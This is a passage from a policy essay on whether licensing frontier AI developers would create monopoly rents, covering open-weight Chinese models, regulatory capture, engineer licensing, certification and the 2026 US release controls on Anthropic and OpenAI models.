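Howard would regulate the use of models but not their development, because a model harms nobody unless someone uses it. Ball replies that if criminals used a model to commit 10,000 frauds in a day, the police would have to pursue each fraud, while the developer might have no duty to prevent more.

### Whether the rents could last

When a state licenses barbers, fewer people cut hair and the price goes up. Excluding an AI developer doesn't by itself reduce supply, because one model can serve any number of customers, given enough chips. Customers still lose if the remaining developers compete less. So far, a handful of developers have competed hard. In 2025 OpenAI charged $10 for its o3 model to read a million tokens (words or parts of words), and $1.25 for its better successor, GPT-5. But OpenAI had rivals close behind it then,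 and a licence requirement might have excluded some of them.

Foreign competition is also harder to shut out. A physician trained abroad must come to the United States and satisfy a licensing board, but a company can download a Chinese open-weight model in an afternoon. In November 2026 a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on China found that American businesses already used such models widely. The models were cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best models, and no American open-weight model could compete with them on both price and performance.

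According to the investigation, as reported in IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Both companies said they had paid the Chinese developers nothing.

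A licensed American developer could not charge Airbnb much more for this work than it costs to run Qwen. It might be able to charge its existing customers more for a while, because switching models takes time. DoorDash told the committees that replacing one Chinese model built into a larger system could take six months.

The limit is weaker for work that only the best models can do, and most licensing plans would cover those models. Goldstein and Salib expect any chance to charge monopoly prices for such work to be short. Each lead may well be short, but if a licence kept newcomers away from the frontier, the same few companies could hold one lead after another.

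Congress could also protect licensed companies by banning unlicensed foreign models. The committees' chairmen compared the Chinese models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports their warning that removing the models later would take years and cost taxpayers billions. A ban would have some of the effect of the American Medical Association's recommendation that physicians be citizens, though it would have a national security rationale that the citizenship rule lacked.

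Open-weight models weaken both the safety case for licensing and the economic case against it. If a company such as Airbnb can download an unlicensed model, a terrorist can too. A licence gives the most protection while only licensed companies have a dangerous capability, which is also when they can charge the most for the model's other uses. Once a free model catches up, both the protection and the rent largely disappear. Critics therefore can't easily argue both that licensing can't contain AI and that it will create lasting monopolies. Both could be true if only law-abiding American start-ups obey the rule, in which case the country would lose some competition and gain little safety.

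### Who writes the exam

Practitioners usually control the boards that license their trade. An AI agency would have its own officials, and Blumenthal and Hawley wanted strict conflict-of-interest rules for them. But those officials would have to learn from others what to test. Smith wrote that industry and universities had most of the expertise in machine learning and that the federal government lacked it. Ball argues that regulators who know less than the companies find it hard not to defer to them, even when nobody is corrupt.

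Wheeler's experience suggests that an industry can weaken its regulation without having seats on the board. Broadcasting licences once came with duties to promote competition, fairness and a diversity of voices. He says the industry got these duties weakened or removed, until the licences mainly protected the businesses that held them. His example is less useful for judging limits on entry, because two stations cannot use the same frequency in the same place. A broadcasting licence therefore has to exclude somebody, whereas an AI agency could license every developer that qualified.

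Anderljung and colleagues suggest making officials wait before they take jobs in the industry, and involving outside experts and a wide range of interest groups. Agencies can also acquire expertise. The Food and Drug Administration had approved more than 500 medical devices that use AI by October 2022, although a device with one defined purpose is easier to judge than a general-purpose model.

AI developers also share fewer interests than barbers do. All barbers gain if there are fewer barbers. But a rule that developers must monitor how people use their models would be easy for OpenAI to follow, because its users come to its own servers, and often impossible for a developer of open-weight models. If companies captured an AI licensing agency, some of them might use it against others, much as Kiesling feared.

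Ball is at least as worried about capture by outsiders. Lawyers, doctors and teachers could lose work to AI, and a single powerful regulator would give them one place to lobby. They might, for example, ask it to require that a licensed professional review any AI output that competes with their work. The rents would then go to people who already hold occupational licences.

### Licensing the engineers

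Sharma proposed literal occupational licensing, under which only licensed engineers could build AI. They might need a degree, an exam or work experience, and they could lose their licences or face malpractice suits for breaking the profession's rules. A body of AI engineers would write those rules and decide what counts as AI engineering.

She thought licensing engineers would be better for competition than licensing companies, because an engineer could take the licence to a new start-up and show it to investors. Unlike a company licence, it would also give engineers a reason to refuse when an employer told them to skip a safety check, since obeying could end their careers.

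But Sharma's plan has the feature Friedman most distrusted, because people already in the profession would decide who else could join and how much work to reserve for themselves. She expects independent engineers to set fairer standards than companies would. These engineers may well care less about their employers' profits, but they would still gain from a shortage of engineers. A start-up would avoid the cost of a company licence but pay more for staff, and self-taught programmers might not qualify at all. Guha and colleagues add that licensing laws, combined with racist admissions to unions and professional schools, may have sharply reduced the number of Black Americans in medicine and plumbing. They worry that licensing could make machine learning even less representative.

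For this proposal the measurements by Kleiner and others are directly relevant, though they come from very different jobs.

### Certification and registration

Friedman preferred certification to licensing, but certification helps less when the person harmed isn't the customer. Someone planning an attack won't be deterred by a model's lack of a certificate.

Ball's proposal gives developers a different reason to want a licence. A government commission would authorise several private bodies to set safety standards and audit developers every year. Joining would be voluntary. A certified developer could not be sued in tort, the law of compensation for injury, when a customer misused its model to harm someone, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. To discourage developers from choosing the laxest certifier, the commission could close a negligent one, and all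 its clients would lose their protection. In theory this is a strong deterrent, but a commission might hesitate to punish careful developers along with careless ones.

The incentive works best on rich companies. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance each year that users of a model will do $1 billion of damage, for which a court would hold the developer liable. The expected damage is $10 million a year. Suppose also that certification costs $1 million a year and halves the risk. A developer worth $100 billion would bear all of the damage, so certification would cut its expected loss by $5 million a year, and it would pay. A developer worth $20 million can lose only what it has, so its expected loss is $200,000 a year and it would not pay, even though certification would cut the expected damage to the public by $5 million a year.

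Certification on these terms leaves newcomers free to compete, which is its main advantage over a licence. But the least solvent developers would go unsupervised, and some victims of certified developers would go uncompensated. Ball accepts that certifiers would need to hire from the industry, and suggests requiring those staff to sell their shares.

Registration would burden newcomers less than licensing. Anderljung and colleagues wanted registration alongside safety standards whether or not licensing followed, so that regulators would know who was developing what. But Guha and colleagues doubt that officials could write criteria that track risk, and they warn that heavy paperwork would slow the academic and open-source researchers who produce much of the public knowledge about these models.

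Guha and colleagues found similar problems with the alternatives to licensing. Disclosure helps only if somebody can check what is disclosed. Auditors could do this, but no federal agency was ready to carry out the audits, and private auditors may not be independent of the companies. New York City twice delayed enforcing a law that required bias audits of hiring software, after many people asked what the audits had to include. Guha and colleagues would start with reports of harmful incidents and public oversight of private auditors, and would not create a powerful new agency.

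They also point out that the names can mislead. The Environmental Protection Agency "registers" pesticides, but only after weighing the costs and benefits of each one, which makes registration a licence in Friedman's sense. Blumenthal and Hawley similarly mixed the terms "registration" and "licence". Registration stays cheap for a small AI developer only as long as the agency cannot refuse it.

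## What companies and the government did after 2023

The critics of 2023 expected leading AI companies to seek licensing and benefit from its protection. Within two years, the companies that had asked for licensing were arguing against it. When the US government started controlling the release of models in 2026, it began with the leading companies.

### OpenAI's changes of position

After interviewing Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Axios (2025) wrote that by March 2025 the top AI companies had gone from "begging for regulation" to promoting growth and victory over China. When Altman returned to the Senate that May, Senator Ted Cruz asked how harmful it would be for the United States to copy the European Union and create a "heavy-handed prior approval" process for AI. Altman replied, "I think that would be disastrous," according to Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025). Microsoft's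 Brad Smith, who had compared an AI licence to a driving licence two years earlier, agreed and also warned against pre-approval by the states.

Cruz's wording encouraged that answer, and Altman did not reject all regulation. When Senator Brian Schatz asked whether self-regulation was enough, Altman said no, but added that he had grown more afraid of policy going too far. Asked whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology should set standards for AI, he said it could help but wasn't needed, while the other three witnesses said it was needed.

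Altman's main argument to Cruz was that if rules stopped American companies from building what people wanted, people would use a better product from somewhere else. He also said that the American lead over China was "not a huge amount of time". If he was right, a licence that bound only American companies was worth less to OpenAI than the critics had assumed, because it would not exclude Chinese companies.

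In June 2026 Altman returned to Washington and urged Congress to reject bills that would make developers get federal approval before a release, and to fund more testing at the Department of Commerce instead (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*). In the same week OpenAI published *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), which proposed strengthening the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the department's AI testing body. According to CSO Online (2026), OpenAI wanted federal evaluation of the most capable models to be mandatory but did not want regulators to decide whether a company could deploy them, so a bad result would not by itself stop a release.

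OpenAI asked for more in September. Lehane's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) called for mandatory national rules on testing, independent assessment, cybersecurity and incident reporting. It also called for developers to be required to monitor their models for misalignment, meaning behaviour that violates what people intended. Stanciuc's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (2026) adds "alignment-evaluation gates before deployment" to the list, which would hold a model back until it passes tests for misalignment. In Lehane's text, though, the gate is one OpenAI had introduced for itself, before it let more of its staff use a new model called Astra. Lehane did not ask for a gate controlled by the government, which would be close to a licence.

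OpenAI changed its position on government permission between 2023 and 2025 and had not changed it back, though its support for compulsory testing grew in 2026.

### Two readings of the reversals

These events do not fit easily with a simple theory of capture. OpenAI had more to protect in 2025 than in 2023, with over 500 million people using ChatGPT every week, yet Altman opposed the rule that, on that theory, would have protected it. In 2026 Lehane wanted the requirements to apply only to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" at the frontier, not to start-ups or small developers, and said they should not be used to restrict open-weight models. Such rules would put nearly all the cost on incumbents.

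Others think that companies back whatever suits them at the time. Zvi Mowshowitz's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* quotes the policy researcher Peter Wildeford, who guessed that Altman in 2025 was representing his business and fitting in with the mood in Washington. OpenAI's business had changed. *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could 'slow down' U.S.* (Goldman, 2025) reported that nearly a fifth of the company's staff worked in sales, and that half of the staff who had focused on long-term risks had left by the previous summer. Stanciuc observes that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind.

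That is probably true, but if both asking for a licence and opposing one show self-interest, nothing a company does could count against the theory. A stricter version would predict which rules companies will accept and which they will resist. For example, they might accept duties they already perform and resist any power to delay their products. OpenAI's positions in 2026 fit that prediction well, since it was already testing its models.

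Anthropic, another leading developer, fits the economists' critique less well. On the day the government forced it to withdraw two of its models, the company said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in law.

Lehane attributed OpenAI's new support for some California bills, which it had earlier declined to endorse, to the recent jump in model capabilities. A company acting in good faith would change its mind for that reason. But models also became more capable between 2023 and 2025, when OpenAI became less supportive of regulation, and politics explains that earlier change better.

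The prediction that incumbents seek licensing was right about OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023 but wrong about both in 2025. At most, this shows that leading AI companies do not always want licensing, whereas established trades seem to.

### The release controls of 2026

The government began to change course in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that a new model, Mythos, was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. At first officials relied on requests. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* pointed out that the White House had no specific authority to block a model, and that Anthropic could in theory have refused. Dean Ball, the policy researcher who had proposed private certification in 2025, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

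On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He had postponed the signing in May over worries about American competitiveness, and the final version cut the government's review period from 90 days to 30, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The order gave agencies 60 days to set up two things:

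- a classified test of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, with the director of the National Security Agency deciding which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models";
- a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and help to choose those partners.

The order also contains the administration's clearest denial that this is licensing, a statement that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* reports that officials contrasted their approach with the Biden administration's, which they called top-down, and described themselves as working "hand-in-hand with American industry".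 The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also describes the order as stopping short of formal licensing. But the denial covers only that section and does not limit the government's existing powers under other laws, one of which the Commerce Department used ten days after the order.

Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with added safeguards, to the public on 9 June. On the evening of 12 June it received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The letter required a licence before any foreign person could use Fable or Mythos, even one who worked for Anthropic in the United States. Anthropic could not identify its foreign users at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

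The government and Anthropic disagreed about the danger. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, apparently after another US company raised it with senior officials. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic replied that the method had turned up only a few minor flaws, all previously known, and that other public models could find them too. It argued that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so. The government had not published its evidence or even the letter, which Bloomberg obtained four days later.

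The legal basis was new as well. Mayer Brown notes that the Commerce Department had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting someone use software remotely was not an export. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers.

On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the controls on Mythos, but not on Fable. The same day, OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, to only a small group of customers. Altman had planned an open launch and said the government had asked for the change. He told staff the administration would approve customers case by case, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*. OpenAI said such a process should not become the long-term default. On 8 July Axios reported the administration had given the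 "green light" for a broad launch.

Lutnick had meanwhile withdrawn the controls on Anthropic completely. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that at the same time, possibly in return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in its models, tell the government about malicious activity and work with it on future releases. In early August the administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework and declined to publish it. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Adam Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it, including which models it covered and who had been allowed to read it.

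The letter of 12 June imposed a licence in the economists' sense, because it made foreign access without permission illegal. American access also ended, for practical reasons. GPT-5.6 is a less clear case, because OpenAI agreed to a request and no published rule made a wider release illegal. But OpenAI agreed two weeks after seeing what had happened to Anthropic. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that Anthropic officials had turned down a request to pause. "De facto licensing" seems a fair name for the events of June and July. Whether the name still fits is harder to say, because it depends on what happens to a developer that declines to take part, and nobody outside the process has seen the terms.

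### Who bore the cost

The first burdens fell on Anthropic and OpenAI, while companies with weaker models kept selling them as before. The critics had predicted the reverse, though the delays were short. OpenAI waited 12 days for GPT-5.6 to be cleared. If followers are about six months behind, as Goldstein and Salib estimate, that used up roughly 7 percent of OpenAI's lead. A full 30-day review would use up about 16 percent.

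Incumbents could still gain protection later. A later competitor whose model becomes good enough to be covered will face a test whose contents it cannot see, run by officials who already know the companies ahead of it. In September Altman called the government's review of Astra a "productive process", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). That may be an early sign that an incumbent is getting comfortable with review, but a company whose model is under review has good reason to speak well of its reviewers.

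Some of the gains went to customers. A security company on the list of trusted partners could use Mythos while its competitors could not, and could presumably charge for the advantage. The list was meant to give defenders a head start, which was a defensible reason for the restriction. Still, the government was deciding which companies in other industries got a valuable tool first, and none of the critics discussed earlier had predicted that.

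### Secret discretion and Friedman's rents

Ball thought the worst feature of the new system was that nobody knew how to satisfy it. In *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the Foundation for American Innovation's site, he wrote that even the administration did not seem to know which safety practices would make it comfortable with a broad release. He had just announced that he was joining OpenAI, which had an interest in the matter, but he wrote on his blog, Hyperdimensional, that the essay did not represent OpenAI's view.

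Ball's *Leviathan Waking* (2026) tells the story as a parable about a world without a Food and Drug Administration. A drug company that has long called for stricter regulation skips a new, voluntary government safety check. A few patients end up in hospital, and the government bans the drug indefinitely without explaining what would get the ban lifted. The parable captures the lack of stated conditions, but it is a little unfair to Anthropic. The agencies had until August to design the voluntary framework, so Anthropic had no finished process to skip in June. Anthropic also says it worked with the US government to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch.

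Conner, who runs technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, reached much the same view as Ball, a former Trump adviser. In the center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he argued that the president now decided what standards a model must meet, who got it early and when the public could have it, without explicit authority from Congress. He imagined the administration giving the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election and refusing the Democrats. A president could also hold back one company's model while clearing one from a competitor his family had invested in.

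Conner gave no evidence that either thing had happened, and he accepted that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He worried that nobody could find out. The Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that this led some people to suspect the government of targeting the company. A published standard would have let outsiders check whether Anthropic's models had failed a test that OpenAI's had passed.

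This problem differs in several ways from the one Friedman described. He worried about practitioners who control entry to their own trade and share the resulting rent. Here officials hold the power, and no company can count on benefiting, since the administration that clears its model in July can block the next one in December. The gains may go to whichever company is in favour, or to the officials, if companies offer them something to be left alone. Economists call this second possibility rent extraction, and a believable threat is enough to make it possible even when there are many competitors.

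But Friedman's main example also worked through informal pressure. The medical schools that cut their intake in the Depression had received a letter, not an order, from the American Medical Association council that approved them. OpenAI's response to the government's request looks similar. Secrecy also allows companies to use the system against each other. One company's complaint apparently helped take another's product off the market, and competitors will have noticed this, whatever the company's motives were.

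Conner and Ball differ more clearly in their remedies than in their diagnoses. Conner wanted Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, with public disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. These safeguards would make favouritism harder to hide but would do little about the rents Friedman described, because a published exam can still be needlessly hard, and state licensing boards mostly publish their requirements already. Ball proposed that independent auditors check each company against its own safety plan. This would take the decision about each model away from officials, but it would again raise the question of who certifies the auditors.

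### Bills in Congress

Blumenthal and Hawley's 2023 framework did not become law. In September 2025 they introduced a narrower bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which replaced the licensing body with a testing programme at the Department of Energy. Developers of the most advanced models would have to take part and give the programme information about their models. Those that deployed a model without doing so would be fined at least $1 million a day. The bill makes testing a condition of release, but it does not quite create a licence in Friedman's sense, because a developer that cooperated could deploy its model whatever the tests found. OpenAI proposed a similar arrangement in June 2026.

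Other proposals focus on testing and disclosure. The Congressional Research Service cites the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, which would require an evaluation before certain models are deployed, and a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, which covers transparency, assessment and security testing for frontier models. Conner described two bills from the summer of 2026, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to address some of the problems he had raised. In September Lehane was still urging Congress to act before it adjourned. Meanwhile, OpenAI was backing state laws, hoping that Congress would eventually adopt the provisions they had in common.

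Of the pending bills, the Remote Access Security Act could do the most to establish a permission requirement. It would let the Commerce Department regulate remote use of technology already covered by its export rules. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that Congress thought the department lacked this power, on which the letter to Anthropic depended. If the bill passed and the courts accepted that an AI model counts as controlled technology, the department would have a much firmer legal basis for requiring licences for foreign access. A developer that cannot tell foreign users from American ones might then have to withdraw its model from both, as Anthropic found in June.
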